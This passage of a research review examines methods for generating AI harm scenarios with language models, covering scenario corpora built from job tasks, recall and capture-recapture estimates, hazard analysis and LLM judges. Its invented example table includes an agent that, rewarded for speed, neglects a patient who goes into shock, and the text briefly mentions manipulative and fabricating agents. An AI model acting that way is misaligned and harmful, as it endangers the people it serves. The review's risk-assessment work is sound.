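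Critics have objected that some people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman largely avoids this problem, because different people saw each version. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Their typical estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. Their typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the combination is less likely than the break alone. The invasion made the break seem more likely by giving people a reason for it.

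The story about David's lift has the same structure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the software neglects a little-used lift, a 10% chance that the neglect traps somebody, a 1 in 250 chance that this happens on the day of the shareholder meeting and a 5% chance that the story goes viral. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.004 × 0.05, or six in a million. But the lift could also trap David on any other day, or leave him unable to reach his office for a week. A team that dismissed the harm because the story was far-fetched would make a mistake too, since the chance of neglect is 30% in this example.

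Asking people whether a story is plausible doesn't solve the problem. In 2024, Barnett and colleagues defined plausibility as whether it is reasonable to conclude that something may happen, so a story can be rated highly and still be very unlikely. In the 2026 simulation, the researchers excluded stories that scored below 3 for plausibility, but this removed fewer than 0.1% of cases.

While a team is looking for harms, a story can prompt useful thought without being a forecast. Barnett and colleagues describe scenarios as conversation starters, and the code-generation developer example shows how even an implausible story can help. But when the team decides which harms to fix first, likelihood matters, and a vivid story can distort people's estimates of it. Nahar and colleagues also say they want to "provoke and persuade", and a story that persuades people to spend money on a risk needs better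 support than one that starts a discussion.

An experiment could measure the two effects separately. Different groups would read the same harm as one line, as a story with ordinary details, or as a story with dramatic ones. All groups would then estimate how many of 100 organisations using the system would experience the harm described in the one-line version within a year. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make fewer conjunction errors when they think in counts like these. If the dramatic story led to higher estimates than the ordinary one, the drama would have made the harm seem more likely without adding evidence.

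The researchers would also count the harms readers added to those in the text, and have engineers test which of these the system could cause. More confirmed harms would show that the story had prompted useful thought. Comparing readers' estimates with incident records or test results would show whether the estimates had become more accurate or just higher.

Until somebody runs such an experiment, a team can reduce a story to its one-line harm before scoring how likely it is, and check the useful details separately. For Grace's story, an engineer could submit a résumé with an unlisted degree and see whether the software records it as no degree.

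## Generating thousands of scenarios from job tasks

Expanding a harm into a story gives a team more detail about one case. To cover more cases, other researchers run the same structured prompt on every entry in a long list of uses or job tasks, then label the answers and sort them into groups. A hospital group that plans to give AI agents to every department could use this method to get a few scenarios for each job without holding a workshop in every department.

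The list of jobs limits which scenarios are generated, as the rows do in AHA!'s grid, so a job that isn't on it gets none. People may also count the scenarios in a large corpus and mistake the most common kind of scenario for the most common kind of harm.

### Having the model write the list

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to list uses of facial recognition and analysis in 46 domains. The researchers specified domains because they expected the model to return only the best-known uses otherwise. Forty domains came from the EU AI Act and its amendments, and eight members of the research group thought of six more. The model described each use by its domain, purpose, the capability involved, who runs the system and whom it affects. For instance, a school might track attendance by matching students' faces with a database.

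GPT-4 returned 138 uses, three per domain, and marked eight of them as unlikely. One of the eight was detecting plant diseases, which has nothing to do with faces but was included because the model had to give uses for every domain, including farming. A second prompt classified 10 of the uses as prohibited under the EU AI Act, 66 as high-risk and 62 as limited or low-risk.

To check coverage, the researchers collected 75 uses from 97 articles and found 72 of them (96%) in GPT-4's list. They matched uses loosely, counting "Detect fatigue in individuals" as found because the list included a system that detects tired drivers. One of the three missing uses would matter to a privacy reviewer: smart glasses that show the names and social network activity of the people in view.

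Twelve developers and thirteen compliance experts then rated the uses. The experts' majority view matched 94.5% of the model's legal labels, but they had seen each label and its justification before answering. They agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of 0.49), and Herdel and colleagues suspect that some simply accepted the label. The developers, who hadn't seen the labels, considered most uses only slightly or moderately risky for society, although the model had classed more than half as high-risk or prohibited.

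### From a job database to 8,356 scenarios

ExploreGen produces uses and legal labels, but someone still has to work out the harms. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) identifies harms directly, starting from an existing list of job tasks from O\*NET, a US government database covering hundreds of occupations.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had already narrowed this database for *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a study of which tasks workers want agents to do. They started with 18,796 task statements from 923 occupations, then used GPT-4o to remove occupations that don't mainly involve computers and tasks that a person couldn't finish on a computer. They also dropped tasks that people do less often than monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. La Malfa and colleagues used a slightly smaller version with 2,078 tasks in 209 roles.

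This filter limits which harms can turn up later. It removes most manual work, along with tasks done once a year, such as an annual safety review. It also keeps some odd cases, such as an acute care nurse's task, "Diagnose acute conditions that could result in rapid physiological deterioration". GPT-4o apparently classified this as something a nurse could do on a computer.

La Malfa and colleagues gave every task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that they chose partly because it could handle thousands of prompts cheaply. The prompt told it to consider three layers of risk:

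- Capability: faults in the agent, in its goals, or in the data and software it works with, and in how these fit together.
- Human interaction: how people use the agent and how it changes the way they treat one another. A manager might start to judge staff by targets that the agent set.
- Systemic impact: effects beyond the task, on organisations, industries, society, the economy or nature.

The model could write up to five scenarios per task. It labelled each one with one of four severity levels and with a layer, meaning the component or interaction the risk came from. It also recorded whether the agent was helping a worker (augmentation) or doing the task without one (automation). This produced 8,356 scenarios, or about four per task.

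### One task's path through the prompt

The nurse's task shows how this works. The answers below are invented, but they follow the format:

| Layer and source | Scenario | Mode | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: agent and goal | The hospital rewards the agent for clearing cases quickly, so it leaves a patient with puzzling symptoms until last, and he goes into shock. | Automation | Critical |
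| Capability: environment | The agent reads blood results that are three hours old and tells the nurse that a bleeding patient is stable. | Augmentation | High |
| Human interaction: agent and human | After a year of good advice, the nurse stops examining patients whom the agent rates as low-risk. | Augmentation | Limited |
| Systemic impact | Every hospital in the region buys the same agent, and all of them miss the same rare condition. | Automation | Critical |

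The old blood results become more dangerous if the nurse has stopped examining patients, because she won't notice the mistake. But the method lists the two problems separately and has no step to connect them.

GPT-4o mini then filed each scenario under the closest category in an existing taxonomy of generative AI harms. The researchers reviewed the scenarios that didn't fit and created new categories for them. They also included 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which people tried to make agents fail. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories.

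Some categories name a cause, such as "erroneous agent actions," and others name a consequence, such as "physical risks." The patient who goes into shock could belong to either, so the size of each category depends partly on whether the classifier sorted scenarios by cause or by consequence.

In a small study, 26 workers each sorted five scenarios and rated the new taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one it extends (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7). The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.027$), but the analysis treated the 130 ratings as independent even though each worker gave five, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

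### How workers and another model rated the scenarios

Forty-five workers from ten roles rated scenarios about their own jobs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers drew ten scenarios for each role, and everyone in that role rated the same ten. This produced 450 ratings of about 100 scenarios, or 1.2% of the corpus, with four or five people rating each scenario on average. La Malfa and colleagues incorrectly describe the 450 ratings as 450 scenarios.

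Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a model from 2025, rated all 8,356.

| Average rating | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.70 | 3.38 |
| Actionability | 3.62 | 3.37 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

A hundred scenarios are enough to show that workers generally find this kind of output plausible, but too few to show whether the rare kinds of scenario are any good. A random hundred from the corpus would contain, on average, 0.4 scenarios about harm to society and 0.1 about manipulative agents. The ten roles also had about 70 scenarios each, compared with an average of 40 across all roles, so the workers came from jobs that the corpus covers unusually well.

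Gemini's scores are close to the ends of the scale. If it gave whole numbers, an average of 1.28 means that at least 71% of the scenarios got the lowest possible score for rarity. At least 80% got the top score for plausibility. (A second model, GPT-4o, put almost all of a sample in the same broad bands for plausibility, which is easy when nearly everything scores high.)

La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the workers found the risks relevant to their jobs, while Gemini recognised patterns from its training text. If so, the two scores measure different things, which would explain the gap in originality. An accountant who has never used an agent may not have thought about losing the habit of checking figures, even though that worry appears many times in the thousands of articles about AI that a model has processed. The workers' score matters more to the accountant's employer, because a well-known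 harm is still worth describing to people who haven't considered it. Gemini's score is a bad sign for anyone hoping to find harms that nobody has described, though it only shows what is familiar to Gemini.

### What the corpus contains

| Category | Scenarios | Share | Labelled high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous agent actions | 2,558 | 30.6% | 88% |
| Human capability erosion | 1,782 | 21.3% | 21% |
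| Operational failures | 744 | 8.9% | 60% |
| Defective agent outputs | 666 | 8.0% | 35% |
| Reputational risks | 518 | 6.2% | 55% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 5.8% | 70% |
| Physical risks | 467 | 5.6% | 91% |
| Discriminatory agent outcomes | 350 | 4.2% | 89% |
| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 4.1% | 25% |
| Strategic management failures | 293 | 3.5% | 71% |
| Employment displacement | 82 | 1.0% | 93% |
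| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 0.4% | 92% |
| Environmental and ecosystem risks | 30 | 0.4% | 84% |
| Manipulative agent behaviour | 8 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Geopolitical and security risks | 0 | 0% | n/a |

"Human capability erosion" means that workers lose skills or stop supervising the agent properly. Most of these scenarios (1,420) concern the loss of judgement and oversight, as with the nurse who stops examining patients. They repeat one idea across many jobs, but the idea is important, and slow harms like this were hard to capture with either AHA!'s vignettes or the models trained on news.

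Recorded incidents, in turn, included a kind of harm that the model missed. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell into the geopolitical and security category, which exists only because of the recorded incidents. Each source contains harms that the other lacks, so a team needs both for fuller coverage.

Erroneous agent actions account for the largest number of severe scenarios, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as the highest concentration of severe risks. But the share of scenarios rated severe is higher for job displacement, harm to society, physical harm and discrimination. GPT-4o mini labelled 68% of the societal scenarios and 50% of those about job displacement critical, compared with 3% of those about erroneous actions. The labels are the model's guesses, so they are weak evidence, but a team that worked down the table from the top would reach the societal and job displacement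 categories last because they are among the smallest.

Experts also worry about harms that the corpus barely includes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. For the next five years, they estimated that dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power and false information would be among the most severe. They were considering AI in general, and a prompt about payroll is unlikely to produce much about weapons. Still, the comparison shows that we can learn little about AI risk as a whole from a corpus of job tasks.

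### Why some harms are missing

La Malfa and colleagues attribute the small number of societal harms to asking about one task at a time. This is plausible because many of these harms arise only from the combined effects of many tasks. One hospital's ranking of applicants hardly changes how many nurses a country has, so a model asked only about that ranking is unlikely to mention a shortage. But if 300 hospitals use the same software, a shortage may be the worst result. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had AI agents trace the wider consequences of a use of AI. The agents came up with many systemic consequences, more than experts did, so models can evidently describe such harms when asked to look beyond a single task's direct effects.

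But La Malfa's prompt also included a question about systemic impact for every task. The published percentages imply that about 1,300 scenarios (16%) have the systemic label. Even if no task had more than one systemic scenario, at least 700 of the 2,078 tasks would have none. Nearly half of the systemic scenarios concern an organisation's reputation or finances. The framework counts effects on organisations as systemic, so "the company gets bad press" was an acceptable and easy answer. The loose definition of "systemic" therefore probably explains much of the gap. The researchers could have kept the task-level approach and ruled out such answers by asking for one harm to people outside the organisation.

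The cap of five scenarios probably mattered less, because the model wrote only four on average and so often stopped before reaching it. La Malfa and colleagues chose five to allow enough variety while avoiding very speculative cases. Avoiding speculation could still leave out geopolitical harms, because the geopolitical consequences of one office task nearly always sound speculative.

Security harms are also hard to generate from job tasks because they often begin with somebody hostile, while O\*NET describes people doing their jobs honestly. The framework covers agents, goals, surroundings and workers but has no separate category for attackers. AHA!'s grid also left out malicious use, and Farsight addressed this by requiring two misuses in every tree.

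The choice of model may explain why only eight scenarios involve manipulative agents. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, before agents were common in offices, so its training text probably contained few accounts of how they misbehave there. Safety training may also have made it cautious. Herdel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's guardrails could lead it to leave out risky uses. Models tend to return to familiar harms as well. La Malfa and colleagues leave tests with other models and prompts to future work, so it is unclear whether a current model would have the same gaps.

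Researchers could test this inexpensively by taking 200 of the tasks and changing one thing at a time: the model, the cap, the definition of "systemic" or the presence of an attacker. The original set-up would give about 800 scenarios, of which three or so would concern society. If one change raised that number to thirty, the cause would be fairly clear.

### Why counting scenarios doesn't measure risk

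The corpus has about four scenarios for each task, whether a hundred people do that task or a million. For a harm of type $c$, the number of scenarios is

$$S_c = \sum_t n_t \, q_t(c)$$

where $n_t$ is the number of scenarios for task $t$ and $q_t(c)$ is the share of them that the classifier files under $c$. The number of harms that agents cause in a year is

$$H_c = \sum_t w_t \, r_t(c)$$

where $w_t$ is how often agents do the task and $r_t(c)$ is the average number of harms of that type each time. Nothing in the method connects $n_t$ with $w_t$, or $q_t(c)$ with $r_t(c)$.

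Suppose that agents correct a million payslips and approve 100 drilling plans each year. If they get one payslip in 1,000 wrong and one plan in 10,000 leads to an explosion, there will be 1,000 wrong payslips a year and, on average, one explosion a century. But if the corpus has four scenarios for each task, half of the scenarios are about wrong payslips and half are about explosions. An explosion may still deserve more attention because of how many people it would kill, but the corpus contains neither its probability nor its death toll.

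The counts also depend on the prompt. If La Malfa and colleagues had required a third of the scenarios to come from each layer, the systemic share would have risen from 16% to 33% with no change in the workplaces themselves.

The researchers write that the frequencies "describe only the composition of our risk corpus", but they don't always treat them that way. Because only 57 scenarios involve an agent making things up, they call fabrication rare and argue that failures arise between the agent and the worker instead of inside the model. But the 57 scenarios show how seldom GPT-4o mini wrote about fabrication, not how seldom agents fabricate. The researchers also rely on the most frequent categories when they advise concentrating risk assessment on the point where people act on an agent's output. That advice may well be good, but it has much stronger support from human factors researchers,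 who have warned since the 1980s that people who rely on automation lose the skills to take over from it.

The finding that augmentation mainly threatens workers while automation mainly threatens organisations has a similar problem. In the corpus, 97% of the scenarios about lost skills involve augmentation and 99% of those about lost jobs involve automation. Much of this follows from how the two terms are defined, because workers can only come to rely on an agent if they still do the task alongside it, and they lose their jobs when it replaces them. The pattern helps a team decide what to ask about each kind of system, but it isn't evidence that either kind causes more harm.

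*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) uses several language models with one fixed prompt to score O\*NET's work activities for technical feasibility and for the damage a failure would do. The risk scale starts with an easily fixed typo, followed by an internal email with a mistake in it. The paper then uses the scores to estimate how far AI will replace occupations. The scores may be sensible judgements, but they aren't based on observed failures, and someone who sees only the final estimate could easily mistake them for measurements.

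Existing data could solve part of the problem. O\*NET records how often workers do each task, and Shao and colleagues combined it with official figures on how many people work in each occupation. Weighting La Malfa's scenarios by these numbers would stop a rare task from counting as much as a common one and show how many people do the work each scenario describes. Estimates of how likely an agent is to cause the harm each time it does the task would still have to come from tests, incident reports or a trial in the workplace.

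## Measuring coverage, validity and novelty

Most evaluations of generated scenarios rate them one at a time, usually for plausibility. This checks validity, meaning whether a scenario makes sense and could follow from the system. A hospital using the scenarios also needs to know whether they are new to its staff and whether the list as a whole includes the harms that matter. Plausibility scores don't measure either of these. If a model writes fifty versions of the story about the nurse whose foreign degree the software can't read, raters could give every version full marks even though the list contains only one harm.

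Novelty depends on the reader. Workers rated the job-task scenarios as moderately original, for example, while Gemini rated them as familiar. Novelty is of little use without validity, since a false or absurd harm may be new to everyone. The most direct way to measure novelty is to have staff first list the harms they anticipate, then count the generated harms that they accept and had not already listed.

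### A list that looked complete

People can also mistake a long, plausible list for a complete one. Fröhling and colleagues had six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, trace the consequences of four AI products through three rounds. Each copy had a different attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "curious". Seven specialists then reviewed 85 of the risks from three of the products: a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people seeking assisted death with providers.

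The specialists called the list broad, and one said it included risks they had never thought about in that way. But they added 19 more. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, since the message might never reach the school or the police. Another expected the assisted-death app to create a grey market in drugs.

The generated list contained 85 of the combined 104 risks, or 82%. It probably contained a smaller share of all the relevant risks, because the specialists had limited time and had just read the model's list, which may have led them to think of similar risks. But the researchers call the published lists illustrative, so other runs of the model may have produced some of the 19 missing risks.

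More runs would not necessarily have closed the gap. The number of different risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs, which the researchers took as a sign of saturation. This plateau shows that the model would have produced little more that was new in response to this prompt. In a comparison of three models, GPT-5 wrote about 122 consequences per run and GPT-4.1 mini about 81, but all three almost never mentioned environmental effects, whereas the specialists who reviewed the toy raised electronic waste.

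### Recall and overlap

To measure coverage, a researcher needs a reference set, a list of harms from an independent source. If $G$ is the set of generated harms and $R$ is the reference set, coverage is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Suppose nurses have made 40 different complaints about hospital rankings. If a model's list includes 22 of them, the list's recall is 55%. The list may also contain 60 harms that no nurse has mentioned yet. Some of these may be wrong, but others may be real, so the hospital shouldn't count them all as errors.

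Recall doesn't show whether a second source is worth consulting. For that, a researcher needs the share of harms that source $A$ adds and source $B$ lacks:

$$\text{added share} = \frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A union representative who can name only 10 of the 40 complaints has a recall of 25%. But if the model missed eight of those 10, adding the representative's complaints to the model's raises recall from 55% to 75%.

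AHA!'s results for the system that scans employees' emails provide a real example of overlap. For each stakeholder, Buçinca and colleagues found an average of 13.67 types of harm in the crowd workers' answers, 14.08 in GPT-3's and 19.17 in both together. The number of shared types is therefore

$$13.67 + 14.08 - 19.17 = 8.58$$

This leaves 5.09 types that only the crowd produced (27% of the combined total) and 5.50 that only GPT-3 produced (29%).

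Ecologists use overlap like this to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, using a method called capture-recapture. To count the fish in a lake, they catch, mark and release one batch, then catch a second. If 61% of the second batch have marks, they infer that the first batch included about 61% of all the fish.

The crowd also produced 8.58 of GPT-3's 14.08 types, or 61%. If GPT-3's types were a fair sample of all the relevant ones, the crowd's 13.67 types would be 61% of the total, which gives

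$$\hat{N} = \frac{13.67 \times 14.08}{8.58} \approx 22.4$$

On this estimate, the two sources together missed only about three types of harm per stakeholder. The figure is only an illustration, because it uses averages, and a proper analysis would make a separate estimate for each of the twelve stakeholders. The method also assumes that the two sources find harms independently, which they almost certainly don't.

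### Why shared blind spots stay hidden

Suppose there are $N$ real types of harm, and the two sources find type $i$ with probabilities $a_i$ and $b_i$. If $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of these probabilities, the expected overlap is

$$\sum_i a_i b_i = N\left[\bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)\right]$$

so the capture-recapture estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + \operatorname{cov}(a,b)}$$

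The covariance is positive when the harms that are easy for one source to find are also easy for the other to find. The overlap is then larger than it would be if the sources were independent, so the estimate is too low.

For example, suppose there are 40 types of harm, and each of two sources has a 65% chance of finding any of the 20 familiar ones and no chance of finding the other 20. On average, each source finds 13 types and they share 8.45, so the estimate is 13 × 13 / 8.45 = 20, which is the number of familiar types and omits the other 20.

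People and language models probably share blind spots, because the models learn from what people write, and this would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the sources specialise in different harms and so overlap less. GPT-3 and the crowd favoured somewhat different categories, so it isn't certain that 22.4 is too low. But harms that neither source can find don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

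Another problem is that Buçinca and colleagues created their codes by reading the completions, so a harm got a code only if a person or GPT-3 had written about it. A harm that everyone missed is therefore absent from the results rather than listed with a count of zero.

The codes are also broad. The researchers point out that one code can cover very different consequences, such as getting a lower salary than you should, or losing a job you got by mistake and then struggling to claim unemployment benefits. If GPT-3 writes about the salary and a crowd worker writes about the benefits, this counts as overlap, which lowers the estimate further. Codes based on an outside source, such as nurses' complaints, would at least reveal some of the missing harms.

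### Choosing a reference set

Incidents that happen after a model has written its list are a strong reference set, because nobody can dismiss them as speculation. But incident records have gaps, even in aviation, where reporting is far more established than in AI. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme, both to generate accident scenarios and to evaluate them. The paper acknowledges that these reports mostly describe hazards that somebody noticed and survived, so they include too few catastrophes. It measures realism by similarity to past events, so a plausible accident unlike any earlier one scores low. Using the same reports for both steps also rewards a model for repeating what they contain.

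Experts can list harms that haven't happened yet, but a small panel produces a short list. In Fröhling and colleagues' study, experts working without AI listed only 7 to 17 different risks per product, and laypeople listed 14 to 20. Recall scores are also hard to compare when they use different reference sets. ExploreGen's 96% was measured by loose matching against uses in articles, while the companion chatbot's 44% was measured against risks that practitioners had listed.

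Affected people know things that experts and incident records are likely to miss, such as which hospital a nurse would apply to next and what she would have to give up. They can also say which harms matter most to them. But they can only describe effects they know about or can imagine.

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 people of varied backgrounds to imagine uses for two hypothetical versions of AI with different capabilities, called Tech-X and Tech-X 10. For each use, participants described the benefits, the harms from malicious misuse and the harms from failure. They also considered what would happen if nobody developed it. This question adds harms that a grid of system errors can't include. For instance, if the hospital had no ranking software, applications might sit unread for months.

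The participants raised harms such as distrust in AI and in institutions, which Mun and colleagues say complement those experts had defined. Their abstract compares the participants' answers only with experts' definitions, so it doesn't show how many of these harms a model would have found.

The 50 types of harm that Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger drew from the public's stories come closer to testing a model, because Barnett and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write about each one. But the prompts named the harm, so its failures on 11 of them show which harms it struggled to describe and leave open which it would have missed without help. A researcher could test recall by describing a news tool to a model and counting how many of the 50 harms it names. *ECHO* doesn't allow a comparison between model and human answers, because it pooled GPT-4's with the students'.

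### Tests against safety engineers

Safety engineering is better suited to such tests because engineers record their hazard analyses in a standard form. Several studies use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or releasing the brake too soon.

Early studies mostly measured the quality of models' answers. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), two analysts experienced with STPA assessed a model's answers about a simple water heater to find what proportion were useful and correct, incorrect, or not useful. This method doesn't measure how many hazards the model missed.

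In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's hazard analyses with those of human experts for an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They conclude that ChatGPT may be too unreliable without human intervention, but may outperform experts in a carefully designed process. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the results more relevant, but ChatGPT still tended to give more conservative and less comprehensive answers. Rating only relevance would have missed those gaps.

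*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) finds that recall settles at about 92% across models on a narrower task, listing every sensor or actuator mentioned in a specification. The figure therefore seems to measure how well models find items in a document, not how well they imagine hazards. A conventional program then combines the components with their possible unsafe actions, which can compound small omissions. If a hazard involves one sensor and one actuator, and the model finds each with an independent probability of 92%, the chance of including the hazard is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%.

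*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. It checks each action that the model, the validation software or the engineer can take against four types of unsafe action. This identifies hazards such as a model call that nobody logs, or a report that goes out with errors unresolved. The analysis covers every combination of action and type, but only for what is on the system diagram. If the diagram leaves out a contractor who edits the prompts, the analysis will miss hazards the contractor creates.

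In *SAFARI*, the largest of these comparisons and the one with the newest models, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers had written for real car projects. They used 1,000 of them to test GPT-5.5 and eight other recent models. In every case, the fault is that the car produces drive force when it shouldn't. Each model receives details such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the distance to other traffic, then describes what would happen and who would be at risk. A judging model compares this description with the engineers' version.

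The researchers tested nine models with two kinds of prompt each, for 18 combinations. Sixteen of the combinations scored at least 0.93 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for reproducing the engineers' chain of causes and its setting was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues write that the models generally describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with this score.

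The model's typical mistake was to leave out the circumstances. In one case, the engineers described a car that surges forward on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a car that speeds up on a straight road and hits the vehicle in front. The slope and distance matter because they affect whether the driver can stop in time. But the published summary of the input doesn't mention a slope. If the full input didn't either, the model lost marks for not guessing it, and the low scores partly reflect details only the engineers knew.

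The models also had to score each hazard, and they often gave a plausible description but an inaccurate score. In 14.9% of the cases where the engineers required special safety measures, the models' scores led to a class that required none. This rose to 41.0% when the models were prompted to write out their reasoning first. A few simple hand-written rules, based on features such as speed and type of traffic, scored severity better than 12 of the 18 combinations, and scored how well the driver could control the situation better than 13.

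These results show that 2026 models still leave out important context. They don't measure recall over a whole set of hazards, because each case already supplies the fault and the situation. To measure recall, a researcher could give a model only the fault, ask it to list dangerous situations, and count how many of the engineers' situations appear in the list.

### Language models as judges

Comparing thousands of scenarios by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or matches scenarios in place of people. An LLM judge can be reliable on a narrow task. When Wu and colleagues compared theirs with certified engineers on 180 outputs, the rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across four criteria.

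Models tend to rate their own text, or text from related models, more highly than other text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore chose Gemini to judge GPT-4o mini's scenarios, but they then checked Gemini's ratings against those of GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o mini.

The two judges rarely gave exactly the same score. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to positive, neutral and negative, the judges agreed on the plausibility of 98.9% of 370 scenarios, which means they disagreed on about four. This looks impressive, but nearly all of the scores were positive. If each judge independently called a random 99.45% of the scenarios positive and the rest negative, the expected agreement would be

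$$0.9945^2 + 0.0055^2 \approx 98.9\%$$

A judge that called everything plausible could do about as well. The researchers could test whether the judges recognise bad scenarios by adding some that are clearly implausible or belong to another job. If Gemini and GPT-4o both rejected those, their agreement would be much stronger evidence that the other scenarios are plausible.

Wu and colleagues tested for family preference more directly. Their main judge was Qwen3.6-Max, so they had both it and GPT-5.5 rate outputs from two other Qwen models. The two judges' correlations with the engineers' ratings differed by at most 0.027. The researchers conclude that family preference is unlikely to explain the judge's agreement with the engineers. That is reasonable, but the test can't rule out inflated scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. If engineers rate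 four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though each of the judge's scores is one point too high. A better test would compare the average gap between the judge's and engineers' scores for Qwen's outputs with the gap for other models' outputs.

When the judge's task is to match generated harms with a reference set, small errors can add up quickly. Suppose the judge wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, and these errors are independent. If a reference harm is missing from a list of 90 scenarios, the chance of at least one false match is $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%. Let $f$ be this chance, $s$ the chance that the judge recognises a harm that really is on the list, and $r$ the true recall. The measured recall is then

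$$r_{\text{measured}} = rs + (1-r)f$$

With a true recall of 40% and $s = 0.95$, the measured recall is 74%. Longer lists therefore score higher partly because the judge has more chances to make a mistake.

### A better test

A good test of coverage would combine independent reference harms with a fair comparison between sources. For hiring software, it could work like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date and describe several hiring systems using only information from before it. Use models whose training text ends before that date, and turn off web search.
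2. Collect harms that came to light after the date from incident records, complaints and interviews with applicants. Merge the duplicates before anyone sees the generated lists, but record where each harm came from.
3. Collect the same number of scenarios from each source. For example, get 100 from a plain prompt, 100 from a stakeholder grid, 100 from people, and 100 from people and a model together.
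4. Rewrite all the scenarios in the same style and mix them up. Have two people who don't know the source decide which ones match the reference harms.
5. Report recall separately for incidents, complaints and interviews, and for the most serious harms. Also report what each source adds to the others.

The matching rule should require the same kind of person, the same kind of cause and a similar consequence. "The ranking could be biased" is too vague to count as a match for the nurse whose degree the software can't read. The researchers can also hide decoys in the reference set, such as harms from a farming system that nobody would expect hiring software to cause. The share of decoys that get a match gives a rough estimate of $f$, though realistic decoys from related systems would be a harder test.

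The reference set also has to be large. If recall is around 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent harms and 22 points with 20. A single hospital is unlikely to have enough reference harms, which is a good reason to include several systems.

The newest models are harder to test because researchers have to wait for new harms to appear after the cut-off date, and slow harms may take years. Private records can shorten the wait. If a hospital's complaint files have never been online, a current model can't have learned those cases, whatever their date. It may have been trained on complaints about similar software, but using that knowledge is a legitimate way to anticipate harm.

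The same test could measure novelty if hospital staff listed the harms they expected before seeing the scenarios. Researchers could then count the generated harms that matched a later complaint but that no staff member had listed.

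## Why models return to familiar harms, and what makes their output more varied

After a language model has listed many harms for a system, it tends to list the same kinds again. Fröhling and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini trace the consequences of AI products, then sorted the risks from 30 runs into six themes, such as social, economic and environmental. The mix of themes barely changed from run to run, with an average similarity above 0.95. This is to be expected, since each run draws from the same probabilities. More runs can add another social harm, but they will rarely reach a theme the model almost never writes about.

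The narrowing also happens within themes. Nearly all the stories about well-being that GPT-4 wrote for Barnett and colleagues involved mental harm. Changing the model doesn't always help, since all three models that Fröhling and colleagues compared wrote mostly about social consequences and hardly ever about environmental ones.

### How alike the answers are

Larger studies of repetition use other open-ended requests, such as slogans, metaphors and hypothetical scenarios. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 requests based on real chatbot conversations, had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, and compared the answers' embeddings using the same cosine measure as Farsight. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two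 models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

Answers to different requests, which score only 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline for these figures because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and will score higher. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that their median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. A rejection caused by an unreadable degree and one caused by a career break could likewise score as similar just because both concern nurses and hospital software.

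Some repetition remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues sampled with a setting meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas in 750 metaphors about time written by 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the metaphors included a river.

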